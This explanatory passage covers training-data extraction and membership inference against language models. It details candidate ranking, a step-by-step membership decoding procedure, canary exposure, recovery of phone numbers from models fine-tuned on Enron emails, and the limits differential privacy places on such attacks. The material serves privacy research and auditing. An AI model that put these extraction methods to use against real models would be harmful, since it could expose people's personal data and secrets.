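An experiment can also start from text that a model can reproduce. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* describes how a team at the American University of Beirut used membership scores in an attack on passages from the GPT-Neo challenge. For each of 1,000 prefixes, the researchers generated 20 candidate suffixes, ranked them with a membership score and kept the top one. They compared ranking by likelihood, the probability the model assigns to the suffix, with ranking by ten other scores.

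The elaborate scores hardly improved on likelihood. With the best method of generating candidates, likelihood picked the correct suffix for 50.8% of the prefixes and the best alternative, Min-K, for 51.0%. Comparing each suffix with its lower-case version reduced the rate to 43.7%. On 15,000 prefixes, likelihood reached 49.0% and the best alternative 49.2%. Across eight models from the GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the best score never beat likelihood by more than half a percentage point.

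Model size and the choice of candidates mattered far more. The rate under likelihood ranking rose from 19.8% for the smallest GPT-Neo to 70.6% for the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. On GPT-Neo 1.3B, replacing top-k sampling with a tuned combination of sampling rules raised the rate from 46.5% to 50.8%.

A score can't pick a suffix that isn't on the list, but this can be only part of the reason. In the Delft team's challenge entry, which used 100 candidates per prefix, the correct suffix was on the list but did not have the lowest loss for 17% of the prefixes. If the Beirut team's shorter lists contained even a fraction as many such cases, a better score could have improved on likelihood, but none of the ten scores did so by much.

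None of these scores came from an attack with many reference models, so they can't show whether the likelihood ratio attack would have ranked the candidates better.

### Ranking one prefix's candidates and deciding across prefixes

Choosing among the candidates for one prefix is easier than deciding whether the chosen one is right. The candidates all follow the same text, so differences in topic and style largely cancel out. The adversary also only has to rank the candidates, whereas accepting or rejecting answers for many prefixes requires a threshold that works for every prefix.

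Suppose the true suffix for one prefix has a log probability of −8 and the other candidates are all below −12. Ranking by likelihood then picks the true suffix. For a second prefix, the true suffix is not among the candidates, and the most likely candidate has a log probability of −3. Any likelihood threshold that accepts the correct answer for the first prefix also accepts the wrong answer for the second. Calibrated scores are meant to correct for such differences in difficulty between prefixes. They have little to correct when all the candidates share a prefix, which probably explains why they added so little to the ranking.

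The Beirut team tested the harder decision separately. They took the top candidate for each prefix, as ranked by likelihood, and used each score to separate the correct suffixes from the wrong ones. Here the scores differed much more:

| Score | What it measures | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| S-ReCaLL | How much the true prefix improves the prediction of the suffix | 0.879 |
| Min-K | Probability of the suffix's least likely tokens | 0.839 |
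| Likelihood | Probability of the whole suffix | 0.826 |
| ReCaLL | Effect of placing unrelated, unseen text before the passage | 0.688 |
| Min-K++ | Min-K, adjusted for the model's other options at each token | 0.557 |

S-ReCaLL, the team's own score, has an advantage over most membership tests because the adversary already knows that the prefix is training text and can measure how strongly it elicits the suffix. But adding the prefix's probability to the likelihood score lowered its AUC from 0.826 to 0.700. Every prefix was training text, so its probability was mostly noise when judging the suffix.

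These AUCs make the attack look more reliable than it would be on ordinary training text. At a threshold that accepts 5% of the wrong suffixes, S-ReCaLL accepts 40.9% of the correct ones. About 508 of the 1,000 top candidates were correct, so the adversary would accept about 208 correct suffixes and 25 wrong ones, and 89% of the suffixes it accepted would be correct. But the challenge organisers had chosen passages that were fairly easy to extract. If only ten of the 1,000 top candidates were correct and the score worked equally well, the adversary would accept about four correct suffixes and 50 wrong ones, so only 8% of the suffixes it accepted would be correct.

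### Why benchmark rankings do not carry over

The scores also ranked differently than on standard membership benchmarks. ReCaLL and a variant of it had done particularly well on WikiMIA, but both were well behind plain likelihood at confirming extractions. On WikiMIA, a score can do well just by detecting the age of a text. A second benchmark, MIMIR, avoids this problem by taking its members from the training part of a public corpus, the Pile, and its non-members from the test part. Most membership tests do little better than guessing on MIMIR.

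An AUC of 0.826 in an extraction attack is compatible with near-chance results on MIMIR because the two tests use different kinds of text as members and non-members. On MIMIR, the members are ordinary training passages, most of which the model may have barely memorized. In the confirmation test, every member is a passage that the model has just reproduced, and the non-members are its failed attempts at other passages. Likelihood therefore works well on text that a model can reproduce, even though it is a poor test for training text in general.

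The wrong continuations were written by a model, not a person, so the AUC does not show how often the score would misclassify unseen human text as training data. The team also checked whether vocabulary alone could separate the correct suffixes from the wrong ones. On the larger set, a classifier given only which words occurred reached an AUC of 0.642, compared with 0.833 for likelihood. The model's probabilities clearly added information, but the correct and wrong suffixes also differed in vocabulary.

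The Beirut team got similar results for personal data when it fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for three epochs on Enron emails that contained phone numbers. Given the preceding text, greedy decoding recovered 33.5% and 44.8% of the numbers that occurred once in the training set, and 73.6% and 94.4% of those that occurred five times. Likelihood separated the right numbers from the wrong ones with AUCs of 0.906 and 0.913. An attacker with such a model could therefore recover many of the numbers and judge fairly well which ones were correct.

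### Using membership signals during generation

Ranking candidate suffixes cannot recover the right one if the model never generates it. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) instead use membership decoding, which applies a membership score to each token during generation. They target passages that the model has almost memorised, where greedy decoding picks the wrong token at one or two positions.

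They measure how close a passage is to extraction by counting the tokens in its suffix that the model does not rank first, given the true text before each one. With a ten-token suffix, a count of zero means greedy decoding reproduces the suffix exactly. A count of one means an adversary could recover the suffix by correcting a single token.

Membership decoding works as follows:

1. The adversary sends the prefix and receives the probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens.
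2. It obtains the probabilities of the same tokens from a smaller reference model.
3. It computes a score for each token:

   score = 2 × P(target) / (1.5 × P(reference) + 0.5)

4. It appends the token with the highest score and repeats the process.

Suppose the target model gives a common word a probability of 0.45 and the true token 0.40, while the reference model gives them 0.40 and 0.05, respectively. Greedy decoding picks the common word, but membership decoding picks the true token because it scores that token 1.39 and the common word 0.82.

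The constant 0.5 in the denominator keeps the score from being purely relative. For example, if the target model gives a third token a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.00001, the ratio is 100, compared with 8 for the true token. An adversary using the plain ratio would choose the third token, even though its score in the formula is only 0.004. In the experiments, decoding by the plain ratio recovered almost nothing, even from passages that greedy decoding completed easily. A large relative increase is useful evidence about a passage the adversary already has, but it can be very misleading when choosing the next token.

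Chen and Shokri tested the method on Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using the members in MIMIR and a 70-million-parameter reference model. The next table gives the results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, averaged over seven kinds of text.

| True tokens not ranked first | Share of passages | Recovered by greedy decoding | Recovered by membership decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 10.5% | 100% | 87.1% |
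| 1 of 10 | 8.2% | 0% | 9.1% |
| 2 of 10 | 10.6% | 0% | 0.2% |

Across the five models, membership decoding recovered 4.9% to 9.1% of the suffixes with one such token, and less than 1% of those with two. It also lost 12% to 16% of the suffixes that greedy decoding completed, because the adversary doesn't know where a correction is needed and may replace a token that was already right.

The passages that membership decoding loses appear to cancel out the ones it gains. By the averages in the table, which are a rough guide, greedy decoding recovers 105 passages in 1,000. Membership decoding recovers about 91 of those and eight others, or 99 in total. An adversary that ran both methods could recover about 113, but it would often have two different answers for the same prefix, and the data extraction game accepts only one.

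The experiment shows that membership information can bring out text that a single greedy attempt misses, but two other ways of spending more effort, taking the best of ten samples and using beam search, gave broadly similar results. The membership signal is also weak for single tokens. When the adversary had the true text up to the first mistake, the true token was among the top 20 in roughly three-quarters of cases, but the membership scores ranked it first in only about 3% to 8% of cases for most kinds of text.

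For suffixes with exactly one wrong token, the recovery rate was about the same at 50 tokens as at ten, around 6% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Long suffixes may still be harder to extract overall, because they have more chances to contain more than one wrong token.

Chen and Shokri go too far in describing the 89.5% of passages with at least one wrong token as partially memorised. A model can rank several of ten tokens first because they are common words, and the study includes no unseen passages to show how often this happens. The term "reference model" also overstates that model's independence, because it was trained on the same corpus as the larger models. The score therefore partly measures how much better a large model predicts text than a small one, whether or not either has memorised it.

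### Averages and rare certainties

As the earlier example of an extractor that completes 1% of training passages showed, a membership test can be right nearly every time it answers "member" and still look close to chance on average. The same happens with the AUC. For a test that gives only yes-or-no answers, counting ties as half,

AUC = 1/2 + (true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / 2

An extractor with a true-positive rate of 1% and a false-positive rate of 0.01% therefore has an AUC of only 0.505.

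By contrast, another attack might provide a little information about every passage, but never enough to be certain. Its scores for members and non-members could follow normal curves of equal width, with an AUC of 0.68, about what the likelihood ratio attack achieved on the 140-million-parameter model.

| Test | AUC | Members identified at a false-positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor that completes 1% of training passages | 0.505 | 1% |
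| Small shift in the scores of all members | 0.68 | About 0.1% |

The second attack has a much higher AUC but identifies only about a ninth as many members at the strict threshold. Real scores may not follow normal curves, so the 0.1% is an illustration rather than an estimate. The AUC is useful for comparing how much two training procedures leak about their data overall, but someone who wants to know whether any passages are seriously exposed needs the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate.

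Even with an AUC below 0.7, there may therefore be a small set of passages that an attacker could both extract and identify as training data with near certainty. A single extraction rate is just as incomplete, because it leaves out the many passages whose membership an attacker might detect without being able to extract them. To measure the overlap, a study would have to report both the share of extracted passages that a strong membership attack flags at a low false-positive rate and the share of flagged passages that an attacker can extract. The test on 1,000 high-scoring passages is evidence only about the second share, and it suggests that this share is close to zero for a small model trained once on each passage. The first share should be high when the extracted text is hard to guess, because extracting such text is itself strong evidence of membership.

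Even at a low false-positive rate, some individual decisions are unreliable. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same set of about 500,000 passages, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training data. The AUC stayed at about 0.75 across the copies. But at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct "member" decisions were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips, meaning that the attack flagged the passage in only about half of the copies.

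The researchers conclude that such a decision is not reliable evidence of membership, even when it is correct. That criticism is fair if the question is whether the training procedure tends to expose a passage. It is less convincing for a single released model, because the copies may really differ in what they retain. Hayes and colleagues themselves found that passages used late in training were easier to identify, so whether a passage leaks from a model could depend on when it appeared in that model's training. An attacker has only the released model, and if that model exposes someone's data, it doesn't protect them that another training run might not have retained it.

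## Whether differential privacy limits the extraction game

Differential privacy limits every attack on a model, including those nobody has invented, by capping how much one training record can change the outcome of training. Testers can only measure what leaks through the attacks they try, and someone may later find a better one. The cap applies directly to membership inference, but its effect on extraction also depends on how easily an adversary could guess the text without the model. Nobody knows this for ordinary prose, though testers do know it for secrets they made up themselves.

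### Planted secrets and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, measured leakage with canaries, made-up secrets that a tester plants in the training data. For a four-digit code, the test works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a format with blanks, such as "The alarm code is" followed by four digits.
2. They fill the blanks at random, so each of the 10,000 codes is equally likely.
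3. They add the sentence to the training data, once or several times, and train the model.
4. They compute the model's probability for all 10,000 versions of the sentence and sort them from most to least likely. The true code's position is its rank.

The exposure of the canary is then

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank)

A four-digit code that ranks first has the highest possible exposure, log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3. If only 1234 ranks above the alarm code, the alarm code has an exposure of 12.3. A code ranked 100th has an exposure of 6.6, and one ranked 5,000th has an exposure of 1. Each additional point of exposure halves the number of codes an adversary has to try when working down the list.

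If the 9,999 unused codes serve as controls in the conformal test, the canary's p-value is its rank divided by 10,000, and its exposure is −log₂ of that p-value. The controls are comparable to the canary because the tester drew its code at random.

A secret can have high exposure and still not appear under greedy decoding. In one experiment, a small model ranked the planted number 281265017 first among a billion candidates, yet the most likely digit after "The random number is" was 0. Carlini and colleagues therefore used a search that always extends the most probable partial number. It found a planted nine-digit number after about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. In tests on many models, the search always succeeded when the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. These estimates can exceed the true maximum for nine digits, which is about 30, because the researchers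 calculated them by fitting a curve.

Researchers still use the measure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) compares the likelihood of the true code with that of other codes to detect slight memorisation that doesn't show up in generated text.

Carlini and colleagues also used a canary to test differentially private training. For each training example, the usual method computes a gradient, the direction to move the weights to fit that example better. It shortens any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, adds random noise to the sum of the gradients, and uses the result to update the weights. A single example can then move the weights only slightly, and the noise hides much of that movement.

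Without differential privacy, the canary had an exposure of 31.0 and the researchers could extract it. In seven models trained with the differentially private method, its exposure was between 1.1 and 3.6, and they could not extract it from any of them. The best private model had a test loss of 1.26, compared with 1.17 for the best non-private model. Poor learning alone does not explain the low exposure, because a non-private model with a much worse loss of 1.86 had an exposure of 9.5.

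The result is good evidence that clipping and noise help prevent extraction, but weak evidence that the formal guarantee does. One of the protected models had an epsilon of a billion, and a guarantee that loose rules out practically nothing. A limit that holds against every possible attack has to be proved mathematically.

### From one record to one secret

The informed adversary in the earlier reconstruction game knows every training record except the target. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, call a training procedure (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if no such adversary can reconstruct the target to within an error of η with probability greater than γ. The limit also applies to an adversary with only a prefix and query access, provided the prior accounts for what the prefix reveals.

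Let κ be the success probability of the best adversary that ignores the model. For a random four-digit code and an exact match, κ is 0.0001. Under pure differential privacy, meaning δ = 0, Balle and colleagues prove that

success probability ≤ e^ε · κ

For exact extraction, the proof takes three steps:

1. Train a model without the target record. If the other records reveal nothing about the secret, neither does this model, so an adversary outputs the secret with probability at most κ.
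2. Now add the record. The adversary computes its answer from the model, so "the adversary outputs this particular secret" is one of the outcomes that the guarantee covers. Its probability can rise by a factor of at most e^ε.
3. This holds for every possible secret, so it also holds on average over the prior.

The next table compares this limit with the earlier limit on telling two datasets apart, (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1), which also caps membership advantage.

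| Epsilon | Membership advantage | Extracting a random four-digit code | Extracting a random nine-digit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.00027 | 3 in a billion |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.00074 | 7 in a billion |
| 8 | 0.999 | 0.30 | 3 in a million |
| 16 | Almost 1 | No limit | 0.009 |
| 40 | Almost 1 | No limit | No limit |

The same differential privacy guarantee can give almost no protection against membership inference but strong protection against the extraction of a long random secret. At ε = 8, an adversary's odds of success can improve by a factor of up to e⁸, or about 2,981. That is enough to turn a coin flip about membership into near certainty, but it raises the chance of guessing a random nine-digit code from one in a billion to at most about three in a million.

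The last row shows what happens at ε = 8 if the training data contains five copies of the record. Removing each copy can change a probability by a factor of up to e⁸, so removing all five can change it by up to e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. A factor this large leaves no limit on extracting either code, but the guarantee would still protect a suffix of 50 tokens drawn uniformly at random, for which κ is about 10⁻²³⁵.

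If δ is not zero, it is added to the limit. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the limit for one copy of the nine-digit code at ε = 8 rises from 3 to 13 in a million.

### Why a limit on advantage is weaker

The earlier inequality between the games gives a much weaker result. It limits the win rate to the best membership advantage plus predictability, which at ε = 8 is 0.999 plus almost nothing. Theorem 3 of Salem and colleagues also starts from an advantage, that of an adversary who must tell which of two neighbouring datasets the challenger used. Its assumptions are:

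- The error measure is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality.
- A reconstruction adversary gets within error η of the target with probability γ, and γ is at least one half.
- Whichever record one picks, a fresh draw from the prior differs from it by more than 2η with probability at least α.

Some adversary can then distinguish the datasets with an advantage of at least 2α(γ − 1/2). Rearranging gives a limit on reconstruction:

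γ ≤ 1/2 + (largest possible advantage) / (2α)

For a random four-digit code and exact matches, α is 0.9999. At ε = 1, the largest possible advantage is 0.46, so the theorem limits γ to about 0.73, whereas the direct bound is 0.00027. The theorem cannot give a limit below one half, so it cannot rule out an adversary that reconstructs 40% of secrets.

A better proof could not close most of this gap. A training procedure could publish the target record in full with probability 0.46 and otherwise reveal nothing about it. Its membership advantage would be 0.46, yet an adversary could extract a secret of any length at least 46% of the time. A developer who knows only that membership advantage is at most 0.46 can't rule out this procedure. Pure differential privacy rules it out at every epsilon, because the procedure can publish the record only when it is in the training data.

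Balle and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose an adversary has narrowed the target down to two records and considers one of them e^ε times as likely as the other. If access to the model never lets such an adversary do better than choosing the likelier record, whatever the two records are, then training satisfies pure differential privacy with that epsilon. Meeting this condition requires protecting against choices between two candidates, which are close to membership inference, and not only against the extraction of long secrets.

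### Passwords and names

People rarely choose secrets uniformly at random. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds*, extend to attacks on many people at once the limit that Liu, Evans and Xiong apply to a single text. If p is the probability that the adversary's guess would have been right without the model, the limit for each target is

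e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p)

The theorem assumes pure differential privacy, where neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one record. It also assumes that the targets are independent of one another and that success is measured by a sum of separate scores, such as the number of passwords recovered. The chance of recovering at least a given number of secrets is then at most the chance of getting at least that many heads from independent coins, each weighted by the formula. A second theorem covers approximate differential privacy by adding a term that grows with δ and the number of targets.

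For a four-digit code at ε = 8, the formula gives 0.23 instead of 0.30. This improvement depends on defining neighbouring datasets as those that differ by replacing one record. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so the same training procedure can have up to twice the epsilon it would have if neighbours differed by adding or removing one record. A stated epsilon is therefore hard to interpret without its definition of neighbouring datasets.

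Swanberg and colleagues estimated how guessable three kinds of secret are. For the most guessable secret of each kind, they calculated the epsilon that keeps an adversary's advantage at or below 0.05 on Salem and colleagues' scale, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Secret | Source of the prior | Epsilon needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random nine-digit number | Uniform distribution | 17.8 |
| Name in an Enron email | GPT-2's predictions from the surrounding text | 2.37 |
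| Nine-digit password | Zipf's law, under which a few passwords are very popular | 0.25 |

A random canary can therefore make a training procedure look much safer than it is for people's real secrets. But the password figure depends heavily on the assumed distribution. By the formula above, it implies that about 18% of people use the most popular password, and those people are at risk even without a model. The median password is much better protected, with a limit on advantage far below 0.05 at ε = 1, compared with 0.24 for the most popular one.

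The researchers compared these limits with the results of an attack on GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned with differential privacy on 100 canaries, each with ten possible values. At ε = 10, the attack recovered far fewer secrets than the theorem allows. When the secrets were uniformly distributed, an idealised attack on a simple noisy release of them came very close to the limit. For uniform secrets, the gap on GPT-2 is therefore due more to the attack or the training method than to a loose theorem. For passwords and names, even the idealised attack fell short of the limit, so a tighter theorem may be possible.

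### An extraction game with a list of guesses

Che and colleagues define a game that is closer to the way an attacker uses a language model:

1. The challenger draws a secret suffix from a prior and adds it, after a public prefix, to the training data.
2. The challenger trains the model.
3. The adversary knows the prefix and may send any number of prompts, each chosen in light of earlier answers. It sees the model's full next-token probabilities every time.
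4. The adversary submits a list of at most m guesses and wins if the secret is among them.

The prior accounts for the rest of the training data. The prompts, the decoding method and the list may depend on the model's answers but not on the secret. This closes the loophole in the 2020 definition of extractable text. The game also specifies how many answers the adversary may submit and what else it may know, both of which the original data extraction game left open.

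Here κ is the combined prior probability of the m likeliest secrets. The main theorem assumes that neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one record. Under pure differential privacy, the adversary's win rate is at most the smaller of

e^ε · κ  and  1 − e^−ε · (1 − κ)

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, an attacker's chance of extracting a secret is at most δ + e^ε · κ, where κ is the chance of guessing the secret without a model trained on it. If the secret is a random four-digit code for a keypad that accepts three attempts, κ is 0.0003. At ε = 8 with negligible δ, the limit is 0.89, compared with 0.30 for one attempt.

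The theorem includes a converse, which shows that the guarantee alone doesn't imply a smaller limit on the adversary's win rate. Take a program that publishes one four-digit code. If the training data contains the alarm code, the program publishes it with probability 0.298 and otherwise picks one of the other codes uniformly at random. If the data does not contain it, the program picks from all the codes uniformly at random. The alarm code is e⁸ times as likely to be published in the first case as in the second, and the probability of every other code changes by a factor of only about 1.4. The program therefore satisfies the guarantee at ε = 8, and an adversary that repeats the published code wins 29.8% of the time, exactly the limit. Language models aren't trained this way, and a real model with the same ε may leak much less.

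Che and colleagues also turn the limit into a rule for how unpredictable a secret has to be. They measure this by min-entropy, which is −log₂ of the probability of the likeliest value. To keep the win rate at or below a chosen risk τ, it is enough that

min-entropy ≥ ε · log₂ e + log₂(m/τ)

The rule applies to pure differential privacy and risks of up to one half. Each unit of ε adds about 1.44 bits to the randomness a secret needs. With one guess and an acceptable risk of 1%, a secret needs 9.5 bits at ε = 2, which a random four-digit code exceeds. At ε = 8 it needs 18.2 bits, which takes six random digits. If the record appears five times at ε = 8, the requirement rises to about 64 bits, which takes 20 random digits.

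The threshold is exact for uniformly random secrets. A less evenly distributed secret may be safe with lower min-entropy, because its m most likely values may have a smaller combined probability than the one used in the formula.

The same calculation applies to audits that try to disprove a developer's privacy claim by extracting canaries. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410M with differential privacy at ε = 4, where the threshold was 9.09 bits at a risk of 10%. Guessing from the prior alone reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below the threshold and none of the 39 above it. Extracting one of the guessable canaries therefore doesn't show that the model leaked it or that the privacy claim is false.

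### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, using differential privacy throughout pre-training. Private fine-tuning alone would protect only the fine-tuning data, and the model may already have memorised secrets in pre-training. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, state a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The unit of privacy (what counts as one record) is a sequence of 1,024 tokens.

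For a secret that occurs in only one sequence, this is a strong guarantee against extraction. The probability of extracting a random code is at most about 7 in 10,000 for four digits and 7 in a billion for nine. The same guarantee allows a membership advantage of up to 0.76, so a membership inference attack could still be fairly successful.

The developers tested for memorisation with about a million passages from the training data. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and compared its continuation with the next 50, counting both exact matches and continuations that differed by up to 10% in edit distance. They found neither kind. All the earlier Gemma models, which were trained without differential privacy, showed detectable memorisation. With no matches in a million trials, the true rate for passages like these is unlikely to exceed about three in a million.

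The test used discoverable extraction, so it may have missed text that repeated sampling or another prompt would extract. It also can't separate the effect of privacy from the effect of weaker language modelling. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, while the similar-sized Gemma 3 1B scored 39.8%. A model that is worse at predicting text will reproduce fewer passages of every kind, including predictable ones.

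The loss of quality also matters. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual-accuracy scores on science topics of 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for the largest GPT-2. Differential privacy may not explain the whole gap between the two Gemma models, because VaultGemma uses the older Gemma 2 design and training recipe.

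### One secret in many records

The most serious objection to relying on these limits is that they apply to individual training records, while a secret can appear in several. VaultGemma's developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate units. They also split long documents into several sequences, so a name that recurs in one document may fall into more than one unit.

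The limits are much weaker for seven copies of a sequence. The factor e² becomes e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, and δ rises to about 0.00002 under the standard conversion that Che and colleagues use. There is then no limit on the chance of extracting a four-digit code, and the limit for a nine-digit code rises from about 7 in a billion to 0.12%. These figures cover only the copies that the developers made themselves. If 50 different web pages contain someone's address, the factor is e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³, which leaves no useful limit for any address.

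The game of Che and colleagues treats the other 49 pages as background knowledge, which keeps the factor at e². But an adversary who knows those pages already knows the address, so κ is close to 1 and the limit is again useless. Swanberg and colleagues similarly warn that the usual guarantee breaks down when records are correlated. Strictly, the guarantee for each record still holds, but it no longer ensures that the information in the record is safe.

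These figures are worst-case limits, and actual leakage can be far lower. Che and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-410M with values of epsilon from 0.05 to 16 and up to eight copies of each secret. They measured no memorisation and extracted nothing, although the theoretical limits at most of these settings were too loose to rule out either. Without differential privacy, eight copies raised the model's average memorisation score by 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clipping and noise therefore protected repeated secrets in this experiment much more than the theorems guarantee. The experiment covered only one small model and at most eight copies, so it gives little reassurance about an address that appears on 50 pages.

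A developer can strengthen the formal guarantee by removing duplicates before training, but this can miss an address that appears in 50 quite different sentences. The developer could instead define the unit of privacy as everything that concerns one person. An email provider could approximate this by grouping messages by account, though the same secret may be in other people's mailboxes. For a web crawl, the developer would first have to identify the people each page mentions.
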